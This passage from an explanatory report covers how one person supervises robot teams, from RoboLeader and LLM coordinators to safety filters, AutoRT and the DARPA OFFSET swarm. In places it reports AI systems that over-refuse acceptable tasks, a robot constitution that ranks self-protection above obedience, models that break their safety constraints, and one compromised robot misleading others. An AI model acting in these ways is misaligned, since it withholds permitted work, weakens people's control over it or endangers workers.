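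A coordinator is most useful when the robots differ and their jobs depend on one another. Forty similar drones can all follow one order to spread out, but the shelf will reach bay 12 only if the humanoids walk it backwards out of aisle 3, the carts keep clear of the humanoids' new route, and another robot takes over the stuck cart's delivery. A coordinator can turn one sentence into a different instruction for each machine and combine related calls for help into a single question. If the coordinator runs on a large language model, the supervisor can state goals and exceptions in her own words.

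Suppose the eight robots run into 24 problems in an hour, and each takes her a minute. If the coordinator solves 18 and combines the other six into four questions, her work falls from 24 minutes to 4. If she also spends 30 seconds checking each of the 18 solutions, her total rises to 13 minutes. The time she saves depends heavily on how much of the coordinator's work she still checks.

### RoboLeader

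Coordinators existed before large language models. In 2009 the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida developed RoboLeader, which managed simulated ground robots for one operator. When an area became blocked, RoboLeader found the planned routes that ran through it, worked out detours that kept as much of each route as possible, and sent them to the operator to accept or change.

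*RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) tested an AI coordinator of the same name with 30 people. Each person searched for ten insurgents and ten bombs, once with four robots and once with eight, and six events in each session forced a change of route. People with RoboLeader took 20.7 minutes on average, while those who had to notice each event and plan the detour themselves took 23.8 minutes. RoboLeader did not significantly improve target detection.

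RoboLeader also did not prevent people from finding fewer insurgents when the team was larger. People who used it found an average of 7.0 insurgents with four robots and 5.5 with eight, about the same drop as in the other group. They also enlarged the robots' video less often, which Chen and colleagues call complacency, although how often people enlarged the video did not correlate significantly with how many targets they found.

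RoboLeader did better in a follow-up study, *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and Qu, 2011), in which 28 people used four robots to surround a moving truck. The software calculated a route from every robot to every point where it could intercept the truck, assigned the closest robot first, and repeated this as the truck moved. People surrounded the truck 63% of the time by hand and 89% of the time with RoboLeader, and they reported a lower workload with it. Full automation also worked better than partial assistance. The software had the truck's position and a street map, so the task required little that only a person could know. It had no equivalent of a warehouse supervisor's most valuable contributions, such as news that a customer has cancelled an order.

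### From a goal to moving robots

Systems built on language models extend this arrangement from routes to whole jobs. The table lists the usual steps for handling the blocked aisle, the points where the supervisor can step in, and the information she needs at each point.

| Step | What the software does | What the supervisor can do | What she needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Takes in her request and loads each robot's abilities and battery charge | Reword the goal or add facts | The coordinator's version of the goal and the robots available |
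| Division | Splits the goal into jobs: back the shelf out, carry it along aisle 6, collect the bin beyond the pallet | Add, remove or reorder jobs | The jobs and their order |
| Allocation | Gives the shelf to the humanoids and the bin to cart 2, which is already beyond the pallet | Swap robots | Who has which job, and why |
| Feasibility check | Compares each job with the robot's load limit, battery and route | Correct a wrong record | The jobs that failed the check, with reasons |
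| Approval | Holds the plan until she answers | Approve, edit or reject it | The whole plan, its doubtful parts and what happens if she doesn't answer |
| Execution | Turns the jobs into movements | Redirect or stop one robot or all of them | Positions, camera pictures and progress |
| Replanning | Reallocates work after a failure | Answer a question or add a lasting rule | What failed, what will change and which of her earlier corrections still apply |

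The feasibility check and the approval cover different risks. Software can confirm that cart 2 has enough charge to fetch the bin, but it can't detect that the customer no longer wants the contents unless someone has updated the order.

Some systems start without waiting for approval and involve the person only when a later step fails. This saves her time but gives her less chance to correct a misunderstood goal before the robots move.

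### HMCF

*HMCF* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this second kind, in which an assistant plans for the whole team and each robot has its own language-model agent. The system uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

At the start of a session, the assistant loads a profile of each robot, including its type, its battery charge and the terrain it can cross. The supervisor can add a robot by uploading its manual, which the robot's agent searches for relevant passages. After the supervisor describes the task, the assistant divides it and assigns the parts. Each robot's agent checks whether its robot can do the job. If a rover gets a job upstairs, its agent should refuse, and the assistant must reassign it.

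The robots begin once the agents have accepted their jobs. The assistant gives broad orders such as "search area A", and each agent translates them into functions its robot supports, such as moving to a coordinate or climbing stairs. If a robot meets unsuitable terrain or runs low on charge, the assistant receives an exception message. It then collects the location, charge and progress of every robot and reallocates the work. The agents check their new jobs before carrying them out.

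The robots' agents therefore do the approving, and the supervisor's approval is optional. The software calls her when an agent and the assistant disagree about a reallocation, or when the robots find something none of them can do. She can also intervene at any time through a chat window. She can write to all the robots at once, or to one by name in the group chat, where the other agents can read the order and take it into account. She can also give one robot an order in a private chat, but the assistant may later plan as if she had never given it.

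Li and colleagues tested HMCF in BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulator of everyday activities. They chose ten tasks in each of five settings (a house, a store, a restaurant, an office and a garden) and ran each task ten times. Every task needed at least three robots of different kinds.

| System | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| HMCF | 92.4% | 15.0 |
| HMCF without the person | 88.2% | 17.0 |
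| HMCF without the person or the robots' checks | 76.6% | 24.2 |
| HMAS-2, in which one language model plans for every robot | 88.0% | 15.7 |
| DMRS-2D, in which each robot has its own language model | 79.2% | 17.4 |
| The best of three systems based on reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 17.6 |

The paper's abstract reports a 4.76% improvement over earlier methods, which matches the gain from adding the person to HMCF (92.4 is 4.76% more than 88.2). Without the person, HMCF completed about as many tasks as HMAS-2, the best competing method, so its lead came from human answers.

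The robots' own checks contributed 11.6 percentage points, compared with 4.2 from the person. Some of the 11.6 points may come from the extra computation the checks use, which the HMCF tests did not control for. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) cites comparisons using equal amounts of computation that raise the same doubt about other multi-agent systems.

The person added 4.2 points under favourable conditions. The supervisor was an expert on the simulator who could answer each request only once, with yes or no. Every answer was correct, so the result measures the benefit of correct answers. A supervisor with other robots to look after would sometimes answer late or wrongly. Li and colleagues do not report how often the robots sent requests.

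In another test, HMCF coordinated a small rover, a larger rover and a four-legged robot, which had to find all the apples in a laboratory. The assistant sent the small rover first because it was the fastest and most agile, and because one robot alone was less likely to cause a collision in the cramped room. When an obstacle stopped the small rover, the assistant gave that part of the search to the larger rover and sent the small one elsewhere. The four-legged robot stood up and jumped to look on the table and chairs. None of the robots could reach the apples, so they asked the supervisor for help, and the team eventually found every apple.

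This one search shows that the steps can work together on real machines, but not how often they succeed. HMCF also relies on a stable connection to cloud-based language models. Li and colleagues say that teams of dozens or hundreds of robots remain a challenge, and they plan to study how non-specialists use the system.

### How a correction gets lost

Suppose the supervisor hears over the radio that the floor of aisle 5 is wet. She types, "Keep the carts off aisle 5 for now," and the coordinator sends them along aisle 6. Ten minutes later a cart runs low on charge, the coordinator replans, and another cart turns into aisle 5.

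In *Structured Authority Injection*, Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to two weaknesses of ordinary messages. The first is ambiguity, because the model has to guess whether "for now" means ten minutes or the whole shift, and whether an urgent delivery would justify an exception. The second is that the message loses influence. The coordinator makes each plan from a prompt containing the robots' current state and a growing history. The state has no entry for a wet floor, so her message is the only record of it, and the model may give it less weight as newer material accumulates.

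Summaries could cause the same problem. HMCF's assistant replans from a summary of earlier tasks and the robots that received them, which keeps the prompt short and reduces errors. But a warning about a floor isn't a task, so such a summary could omit it.

Tran and colleagues replace the free message with a form, which produces one of three types of override.

| Type | What it tells the coordinator | Warehouse example | When it ends |
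|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | A limit that the coordinator's data lack | No carts in aisle 5 | When the supervisor lifts it |
| Priority | How urgent a job is | The shelf comes before other deliveries | When the job is complete |
| Strategy | How the robots should work together | One cart at a time in aisle 6 | At the end of the mission, or after a set number of plans |

A constraint is either hard, meaning the coordinator must never break it, or soft, meaning the coordinator may break it when no other assignment is possible. The form uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets language models call outside tools, but only the supervisor's interface may call the override tools. The server rejects an incomplete form, such as one with no robot number, before the model sees it. The coordinator can read the active overrides but can't change or delete them.

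The software then puts the overrides into every new prompt:

$$P = I \oplus A \oplus W \oplus H$$

$I$ is the standing instructions, $A$ is the active overrides, $W$ is the current state of the robots and jobs, $H$ is the history, and $\oplus$ joins one text to the next. The overrides come before the state and the history because language models tend to give more weight to early text. If two overrides conflict, a constraint outranks a priority and a priority outranks a strategy, so an urgent delivery would not justify sending a robot down the wet aisle. If a strategy is set for three plans, the software counts down by one after each plan and removes the strategy at zero.

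Tran and colleagues are inconsistent about when a constraint ends. In one passage it lasts until the supervisor lifts it, but their algorithm also deletes it once the job it concerns is complete. If the supervisor had attached the warning about aisle 5 to a single delivery, the algorithm would delete it when that delivery arrived, even if the floor was still wet.

### Testing the overrides

Tran and colleagues tested nine language models in eight situations in a simulated grid world, five times each, with and without an override. The table shows how many models had a higher, lower or equal success rate with the override.

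| Situation | Type of override | Higher | Lower | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An urgent job is far from the robots | Priority | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Robots start bunched together and must spread out | Strategy | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Both of the above | Priority and strategy | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| A new job appears during the mission | Priority | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| A job lies in a sealed room | Constraint | 4 | 0 | 5 |
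| Jobs need particular kinds of robot | Constraint | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Robots must pass through a narrow corridor | Strategy | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Two loads each need at least three of five robots | Strategy | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Overrides raised the success rate in 18 of 71 comparisons, lowered it in 13 and made no difference in 40. One more comparison, in the corridor, is missing because DeepSeek-R1 reached its output limit before assigning any jobs. Pure priority overrides raised the success rate seven times and lowered it twice, while pure strategy overrides raised it five times and lowered it eight times, possibly because a strategy leaves the model to work out what "spread out" or "one at a time" means for each robot.

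The method helped most in the sealed-room test. Without a constraint, some models kept sending a robot to a job it could never reach. With a constraint, three models went from completing none of the jobs to completing 75%. But when a new job appeared during the mission, ASI1, one of those three, went from 80% without the override to zero with it. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted whether it would benefit, so Tran and colleagues recommend testing each model before deployment.

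Overrides can also shorten the coordinator's prompts by reducing the number of failed plans kept in its history. The prompts shrank most, by 38%, for GPT-4o in the corridor, but its success rate there fell from 100% to 57%.

The tests leave the main claim open. Models in the comparison runs received no correction, so an ordinary sentence might have helped as much as the form. The software also added each override before the first plan, so the results don't show whether a correction made halfway through a mission lasts longer as a form than as a message. The form determines what the model reads, but it can't ensure that the model follows the correction. At least four of the nine models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably. Nobody has yet tried the method on physical robots. The method also assumes a single supervisor and has no rule for when two supervisors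 disagree.

Even so, the design lets the supervisor open a list of her active corrections and check whether the one about aisle 5 is still there, which is hard to do in a long chat.

### When approval becomes routine

A supervisor who has approved fifty good plans may approve the next without reading it. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, a later study with RoboLeader, examined this kind of complacency. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while RoboLeader suggested route changes. Only 66% of its suggestions were right, so participants had to reject the rest.

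An AI coordinator's reasons can help people reject its bad suggestions. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that RoboLeader's reasons made people less complacent when they had information only about their current route. Complacency increased again when the message included an ambiguous detail, such as the age of the report behind it. When people also had information about the alternative route, reasons made little difference. A supervisor asked to approve a detour through aisle 5 should therefore see the reason for it and some independent information about aisle 5.

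The coordinator can also ask for approval less often. If it reroutes carts by itself and asks only about the shelf, the supervisor has more time for the decision that matters. HMCF calls her when two agents disagree, but this means she won't hear about a bad plan that both agents accept. People over-rely on many kinds of automation, so designers should expect them to approve some requests without reading them, whatever the screen looks like.

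### What the coordinator leaves out

A supervisor who gets all her information from the coordinator can't notice what it omits. Chen, Barnes and Kenny, in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, had people manage four robots with versions of RoboLeader that were 60% or 90% reliable and tended either to raise false alarms or to miss problems. The type of error affected how well people found targets, edited routes and understood the situation. A supervisor can question a false alarm, but a miss, like a robot that fails without calling, gives her no suggestion to question.

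Supporters of coordinators reply that the supervisor can keep a direct view of the robots. HMCF sends status and progress reports to both the user and the assistant, shows the agents' conversation, and lets the user question any robot. But it also converts the robots' camera pictures into text for the agents to share. The supervisor needs access to the pictures too, because if one agent describes a glass door as an open passage, the others will plan to go through it, and a supervisor who reads only the chat might make the same mistake.

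Showing her everything would create a different problem. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that people who received the most detail were probably overwhelmed, while those who received none of the agent's reasoning were probably complacent. A reasonable compromise might be a small display that bypasses the coordinator and shows the robots' positions, their battery charge and, on request, a camera picture.

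The display could also show how long each robot has had a job but been physically blocked. Tran and colleagues propose this as a measure of planning quality because success rates can fail to reflect these delays. Across their tests, GPT-4o's robots were blocked 11% of the time without overrides and 16% with them, although its success rate was lower with overrides in only one of the eight situations. The software can calculate blocked time from the robots' movements, without relying on the coordinator's account.

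### When the coordinator is wrong

A coordinator that misreads the goal may send all eight robots to the wrong place, whereas cart 4 misreading its instructions sends only that cart there. This risk is separate from any errors that the robots pass on to one another. One coordinator may soon direct many kinds of machine. Zhu and Cai describe a proposed standard, which Anthropic previewed in August 2026, for a common layer of drivers that would let AI agents find and operate different programmable devices.

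In HMCF, each robot's agent checks the coordinator's orders, and the 11.6-point gain suggests that these checks catch many bad assignments. But the agents use the same language model as the coordinator, so if one misunderstands something, the others are likely to misunderstand it too. Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of multi-agent designs.

A check that works differently from the coordinator should share fewer of its weaknesses. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which learned models only propose actions. A separate rules engine compares every consequential action with fixed limits, and a tested algorithm, such as one for avoiding collisions, makes the final decision. People set the goals and limits, approve consequential actions and can override the system. The system has coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft. However,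 the paper comes from MSBAI, the company that built GURU, and its strongest evidence comes from fluid dynamics and space operations, so it offers limited support for robot teams.

Fixed limits would keep a cart out of a closed aisle, but they wouldn't detect that the coordinator had sent every cart safely to the wrong bay. A person still has to compare the plan with the goal, and needs a stop command that reaches the robots without passing through the coordinator. Zhu and Cai warn that a takeover button does not prove that a person has effective control. They recommend giving an AI agent more freedom only where evidence shows that people can detect its failures, recover safely and keep control. In the warehouse, the coordinator might at first only propose detours, then make them by itself if its record is good. Every move of the long shelf would still need the supervisor's approval.

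## People set the limits in advance and the robots keep themselves safe

Approving every move of the shelf does not help once the humanoids are walking with it. If one stumbles halfway along aisle 6, the pair will have recovered or fallen before the supervisor has understood the camera picture. In the sixth view, people therefore decide in advance where the robots may go, how fast they may move, how hard they may push and what they must do if something fails. Software on the robots enforces these limits during the action, and people later study what happened and change the limits.

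Setting limits in advance may give people more control than watching the robots does. Someone who has to react to a stumble has one camera picture and less than a second, while someone who sets a speed limit for aisle 6 can take a week, ask the people who work there and try it in simulation. The limit then applies to all eight robots, including the ones nobody is watching.

### What 0.72 seconds allows

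Nguyen and colleagues describe an analysis of two HRP-2 humanoids by Meng-Hung Wu, Shuhei Ogawa and Atsushi Konno. The follower had about 0.72 seconds to take its next step but needed about 1.3, because it adjusted its walk only after sensing the leader's movement as a force. At 0.1 metres per second, the leader covers 7 centimetres by the deadline and 13 by the time the follower moves.

A remote supervisor would have done no better. Suppose the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach her and her order takes 0.1 seconds to get back. That leaves her 0.42 of the 0.72 seconds available to react. A person waiting for a single expected signal can press a button in about a quarter of a second, so she might just manage it if she watched nothing else. If she needs two seconds to look across from the carts and work out what is wrong, the order arrives after 2.3 seconds, more than three times the time available.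 She would also have to choose the right order, because the follower needed to take a step and pressing "stop" would not have helped.

These robots were also slow. If the 7 centimetres is what matters, a pair walking at 0.5 metres per second would cover it in only about 0.14 seconds.

Engineers have responded by improving the robots' control. Wu, Ogawa and Konno designed a controller that commands all the humanoids at once. It kept two to four of them stable in simulation, though it ignores the object's mass. *MASkillBlender* (2026) describes tests of joint carrying in which each humanoid's controls lag by up to 20 milliseconds, a timescale too short for a person to take part. In *Heave-Ho* (2026), each humanoid runs the same control software on its own computer, and the robots exchange no network messages during a task. Teams succeeded in 92 of 100 real trials, but in only 7 of 10 on stairs.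 A person can still lead such a team with spoken commands that start a skill, such as lifting, on every robot at once.

### Boundaries and safety filters

The simplest limits are operating boundaries, such as an area on the map, a top speed or a minimum battery charge. A boundary can also limit force. Nguyen and colleagues describe a controller that lets a humanoid hug a person or help them stand up, with an adjustable force threshold of 5 to 15 newtons.

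A cart that starts to brake at a boundary will roll past it, so the software has to act earlier. The kind of safety filter that corrects a teleoperated humanoid's unsafe commands can do this at any boundary. Many filters use a control barrier function, $b(x)$, which measures how far the robot is inside the safe set, meaning the states that its limits allow. It is positive inside the set and zero at the edge. The filter accepts command $u$ in state $x$ only if

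$$\dot b(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, b(x)$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes. In plain words, the robot may approach the edge, but it must slow down as it gets closer, and it may not cross. The number $\alpha$ determines how early the slowing starts.

Suppose cart 4 must stay 0.5 metres from a pallet. At distance $d$, $b = d - 0.5$, so if the cart drives straight at the pallet, the condition limits its speed to $\alpha(d - 0.5)$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the limit at 2 metres is 1.5 metres per second, so the filter leaves a command of 0.8 metres per second unchanged. It starts to reduce the speed at 1.3 metres and allows only 0.3 metres per second at 0.8 metres. The cart must be able to brake at up to 0.8 metres per second squared to stay within the limit. If a wet floor halves the braking it can achieve, $\alpha$ must be 0.5 per second, and the cart must start slowing at 2.1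 metres.

People are harder to avoid than pallets because they move. Nguyen and colleagues cite a filter for a robot arm that widens the safety margin when predictions of where a person's hand will go next are less certain. The filter cut violations of the safety zone about tenfold, though the study did not measure how safe people felt.

Two humanoids with separate filters may make each other less safe. If a worker steps close to the follower and the follower's filter halts it, the leader is pulled backwards and may correct by pulling forwards. Nguyen and colleagues warn that robots that stabilise themselves independently can make conflicting corrections and increase the forces between them. The pair needs a filter for the shared system, such as one that keeps the smaller of the two balance margins above zero.

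### A simple backup controller

A filter can't help if the robot is in a state where every command is unsafe. Designers can prevent this with a backup controller, a simple program that can bring the robot to a safe state from anywhere within its limits. Before each command, the filter predicts where the robot will be a moment later and checks that the backup would still work from there. If so, the command goes ahead, and if not, the backup takes over at once.

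For a cart, the backup could be braking in a straight line. A cart moving at 0.8 metres per second on the wet floor takes 0.8 metres to stop, so braking must start at least 1.3 metres from the pallet. If the filter checks ten times a second, the cart moves 8 centimetres between checks, so the filter must switch to the backup at about 1.4 metres.

The main software can then be a language model or a learned policy that nobody can fully verify. Safety depends on the backup, the prediction and the sensors, which engineers can test more thoroughly than the main software. Neither the filter nor the backup helps if the sensors miss the pallet.

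A humanoid's backup has to finish the current step before the robot can stand still. If that fails, the last resort is a protective fall to limit the damage. If two robots have a heavy shelf between them or a person beside them, even a well-controlled fall could be dangerous.

### When the link fails

Nguyen and colleagues call the protection a robot still has without a network its "per-robot safety floor". It includes balance, force limits, filters and protective falling. They recommend that every function that depends on the network be able to fall back to it.

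For example, the simulated humanoid that kept its fastest control onboard reused the server's previous result whenever the next one was late. It tolerated a constant delay of 90 milliseconds while balancing in place, but only 25 milliseconds while walking. A humanoid whose connection is getting worse should therefore stop walking before the delay exceeds its limit for walking.

The robots' response should change as an outage continues. After half a second without contact, our carts could slow down and stay out of shared aisles, because they can no longer confirm their reservations. After five seconds, they could pull into the nearest clear space and stop. The humanoids could stop walking and stand still, then later lower the shelf. When the link returns, the robots should discard old commands, since an order to take aisle 5 may no longer be right a minute later.

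### Stopping a team safely

Cutting the power is a sensible emergency stop for a wheeled cart, but it makes a humanoid collapse. Robots that can stand still may also cause harm by freezing. *CoHuB* (2026), a simulated test of humanoid teamwork, includes failures that a badly timed stop could also produce. In one, a robot passing a bottle lets go before the other robot has closed its hand. In another, one of two robots carrying a load loses its grip and the load falls.

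| What is moving | What may happen if it freezes | A safer way to stop |
|---|---|---|
| A cart in an open aisle | Very little | Brake and wait |
| A cart in a junction or at a fire exit | It blocks robots or people | Roll clear slowly, then brake |
| A robot passing an object to another | The object falls | Keep hold until the other robot has a grip |
| One humanoid in mid-stride | It falls | Finish the step and stand |
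| Two humanoids with the shelf | One pulls the other over | Slow down together, stand, lower the shelf |

A group stop for our warehouse could work as follows:

1. The supervisor, a worker on the floor or any robot's software triggers the stop.
2. Each robot checks an onboard record of which robots share a load, and treats those robots as one machine.
3. Each machine chooses the stopping routine for its current state.
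4. Robots that share a load start the routine at the same clock time.
5. The motors keep their power until the load is down and the robots are stable.
6. Before a restart, the software compares every robot's position and job with the plan, and a person releases the group.

The fourth step could use a method that Nguyen and colleagues describe for two small humanoids carrying a stretcher. The leader sends planned commands in advance, each with a time to carry it out, and each robot acts by its own clock. This requires synchronised clocks and a motion planned in advance. A prepared stopping routine would meet the second requirement.

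The pair can't rely on messages alone. If the leader tells the follower to stop and the follower confirms, the confirmation may get lost. Confirming the confirmation has the same weakness, so no number of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee that both robots will act. The routine must therefore work even if one robot starts it late. Engineers have to measure how long a delay the pair can tolerate when stopping, because the 0.72 seconds came from a pair setting off.

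A stop button also shouldn't always make the humanoids lower the shelf, even if the user expects it to, because a worker's foot could be underneath. The humanoids need a separate "hold" command and a way to estimate how long they can hold the weight before their motors overheat.

### AutoRT

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi et al., 2024) tested written limits on a real fleet. Over seven months, Google DeepMind used 53 robots, with more than 20 running at busy times, to collect 77,000 recordings of object handling in four office buildings. Each robot had an arm on a mobile base. A vision model described what was in front of the robot, a language model proposed tasks, and a language model was prompted separately to reject unsuitable ones.

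Both prompts contained a "robot constitution". Its basic rules adapted the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, but ranked a robot's self-protection above obedience because people might ask for something that would damage it. Other rules prohibited tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment. A third group described the robot's body, which had one arm and could lift nothing heavier than a book.

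In 64 scenes, the model proposed 259 tasks, of which 31 were unsuitable. The filter caught 17 of the 31 and also rejected 28 acceptable tasks. The 14 it missed were all tasks for a human teleoperator, who turned them down. A harsher test used a prompt designed to elicit unsafe tasks in scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. A filter with the constitution rejected 34 of 36 unsafe tasks, compared with 4 of 36 for a filter without it. Written rules clearly helped, but the numbers are small.

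Ahn and colleagues therefore kept people nearby, with one person supervising three to five mobile robots or up to eight stationary ones. Someone had to have every robot in sight unless barriers surrounded the work area. The robots paused if the force on a joint exceeded a threshold, and each had a physical emergency stop. AutoRT chose tasks in place of people, but people still supervised the robots as they acted. Ahn and colleagues concluded that some supervision remains necessary because a prompt can't guarantee that a model will follow its rules.

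### From written rules to checked actions

Later researchers have tried to write better rules. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, argue that a handwritten constitution covers too few of the rare ways things go wrong. They had AI models add hazards to pictures of ordinary rooms and turn each dangerous scene into a rule. The software then amended the rules, which raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best result was 84.3%, so the model still disagreed with people in about one case in six. But people can read and edit such rules more easily than they can a trained network.

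A model may break a rule it has been given. According to *ARC* (2026), every major model tested on ASIMOV-2.0, including GPT-5, violated more than 30% of constraints when it had to consider a robot's body, physics and images together. Those models date from 2025. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced the test, reports that extra training improved results, but that such systems still fall short of the standards for industrial safety functions.

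Newer systems check actions as well as plans. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists RoboSafe, which checks each proposed action and the robot's recent history for safety, and can block the action or request a new plan. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that can coordinate different types of robot. It also describes a new test of whether the model refuses unsafe actions and asks for a person when uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halts a humanoid when someone is nearby and resumes once the area is clear.

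These are the company's own claims, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping near people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Hansen and Xu also report that the model placed key moments in videos an average of 0.96 seconds from the correct time. That average error is small enough for judging when a cup is full, but longer than the 0.72 seconds the follower had.

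Robots can succeed at most tasks and still fail to stay within limits. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites simulated tests in which robot policies completed more than 90% of tabletop tasks but behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of attempts. In another evaluation, researchers stopped tests on a real robot after a leading model's unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

### Three risks that a network adds

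A robot can stay within its own limits and still cause an accident because of what other robots send it. Nguyen and colleagues identify three such risks, which they call staleness, correlation and propagation.

Position reports go stale as the carts move. If cart 2 is moving at 0.8 metres per second and its last report is two seconds old, it may be 1.6 metres from where cart 4's software places it, more than three times the 0.5-metre margin. Each message should carry an expiry time, after which the filter assumes that the other cart could be anywhere it might have reached since its last report.

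Delay can also make robots fall. Nguyen and colleagues tested up to 16 simulated humanoids on a real radio network. When the network waited for each robot to request a sending slot, some robots fell on rough ground. When it predicted their needs and reserved slots in advance, delays shrank by up to half and the falls almost disappeared.

Correlated failure occurs when robots depend on the same thing. If all eight lose the same radio link, they all start their fallbacks together, and many may need help at once. Less obviously, if the robots broadcast at the same moments, their shared map goes out of date for all of them at once. Staggering the broadcasts helps. A local fallback protects against a lost link, but if every cart runs the same version, an error in that fallback can affect them all.

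Errors can spread between robots through messages as well as shared training. In teams run by language models, one compromised robot can cause others to act unsafely through the messages it sends. Nguyen and colleagues recommend verifying shared knowledge before the whole fleet uses it. The warehouse could try an update on one cart for a week before giving it to the others. It should also prevent messages from other robots and learned updates from changing a robot's basic limits.

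### Cases that nobody foresaw

The main objection to this view is that people can't write rules for situations they haven't imagined. In an Asimov story that Sermanet and colleagues retell, a robot on Mercury must fetch fuel from a dangerous pool. It approaches to obey the order and retreats to protect itself, so it runs in circles. It stops circling only when a person deliberately walks into danger, which triggers a higher-priority rule.

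A more ordinary conflict could happen in our warehouse. If a worker collapses in aisle 6, a rule that carts must stop near people keeps them from hitting him, but the stopped carts also block the paramedics. The rule forbids moving the carts, though a person would do so at once.

Where the danger is physical, supporters of preset limits can reasonably reply that a safety filter does not need to foresee why a cart is heading for a pallet. A faulty map, a bad order and a skid can all lead to the same collision, and one limit on distance and speed covers them all if the sensors and brakes work. The reply is weaker where safety depends on knowing what an object is or contains. A bottle might hold water or acid, and no speed limit makes it safe for a robot to serve acid.

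In such cases, the robots can refuse or ask. They then depend on people again, but a robot in a safe state can wait much longer than 0.72 seconds. Frequent refusals stop robots from doing acceptable tasks, such as the 28 that AutoRT wrongly rejected, and may lead staff to loosen the limit. People can review each refusal, filter correction and near miss to see whether the limit was wrong or prevented an accident.

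Simulation can find some gaps before anyone gets hurt, but it may miss the ones that involve people. *LEASH* (2026) presents a safety layer for robots run by large AI models. It reports a "Human-Presence Gap", in which robots that worked smoothly in simulation struggled in similar real scenes when they had to work with people. The limits for the shelf therefore need trials with workers in the aisle, first with the humanoids moving slowly and carrying something light.

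## How many robots one person can supervise

Each of the six views offers a way for one person to supervise more robots, but the numbers vary widely. Early experiments put the limit at about ten robots or fewer. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, and Oregon State University's headline, *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, puts the number slightly higher.

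Researchers and companies count different things, so their numbers conflict less than they seem to. Fan-out is the number of robots that each take a share of one person's attention. A swarm figure may include every robot that carried out the person's orders at some point in a shift. A robotaxi ratio divides the cars in a fleet by the people on duty to answer calls, who may know nothing about a given car until it sends them a question. Our warehouse supervisor could manage nine carts by visiting them, send forty drones to survey a roof with one order, and be on call for another fifty robots in a different building. The remaining dispute is whether one person can still supervise the larger numbers of robots when many need help at once.

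### Early limits

Olsen and Wood found that fan-out levelled off near eight simulated robots. Once fan-out levels off, adding another robot lengthens the queue for the person's attention but hardly increases the work done. In another early experiment, which used a search task, fan-out was 1.66 with robots that could not plan and 2.30 with robots that could. The fan-out formula implies that planning cut each robot's share of the person's attention from about 60% to 43%, so the person still had time for only two robots that could plan.

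These limits depend on the task as well as on the person. In Crandall and Cummings' study, every pick-up required a map search, which better driving software would not have removed. Outside the laboratory, people also supervise only a few robots each when they have to keep them in sight. In AutoRT, for example, each person supervised three to five mobile robots.

In all these cases, adding a robot gave the person more work. The early limits are therefore good evidence about robots that regularly need individual attention, but much weaker evidence about a group that carries out one order together.

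### The OFFSET test

The strongest evidence for the larger numbers comes from OFFSET, the programme of the US military research agency DARPA in which RISE's operator commanded 174 robots. Adams and colleagues studied a team that used a different system in the final field exercise, at the Fort Campbell army base in November 2021. Drones and small ground vehicles searched a mock town for printed tags that represented hostile people, explosives and useful information. Some tags had a Bluetooth device that could disable a vehicle until a "medic" revived it.

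The commander directed the vehicles with tactics, such as an order to inspect the outside of a building. A central program called the dispatcher translated each tactic into instructions and could choose nearby vehicles with the right equipment. The commander could also pick a labelled group or name individual vehicles. Before each shift, the team prepared a mission plan, which the commander released in phases. The vehicles planned their own routes, and drones returned to the launch area when they finished.

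The commander could not see the town directly and used a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of it. Two hand controllers let the commander turn, enlarge and move the model. Pointing at a vehicle brought up its battery level, equipment and current tactic. The display also kept a running count of available vehicles, and a synthetic voice announced failed tactics. The commander had no live video, because poor pictures and unreliable links had made it of little use outdoors in earlier exercises.

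Two commanders took turns. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017, and typically used the interface three to eight hours a week. The headline ratio excludes the crew who watched for safety hazards, ran the dispatcher, changed batteries that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and walked through the launch area to revive disabled drones.

Adams and colleagues recorded workload in twelve shifts, four of which used only simulated vehicles. A chest strap measured the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Every five seconds, software estimated several kinds of workload from these signals and combined them into an overall score. Where measurements were missing, it used

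$$W = 100 \cdot \frac{W_m + W_f}{70.4}$$

where $W_m$ is the estimate from the sensors, $W_f$ is a fixed average for the missing parts, and 70.4 is the highest value in an earlier workload model. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1%. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divides by the estimates that did not show overload.) At one estimate every five seconds, that is about half an hour out of 17 hours. The table shows five of the shifts.

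| Shift | Vehicles available | Commanders | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 pm | 26 simulated | One | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| 16 November, 10 am | 91 real, later joined by 30 simulated | One | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
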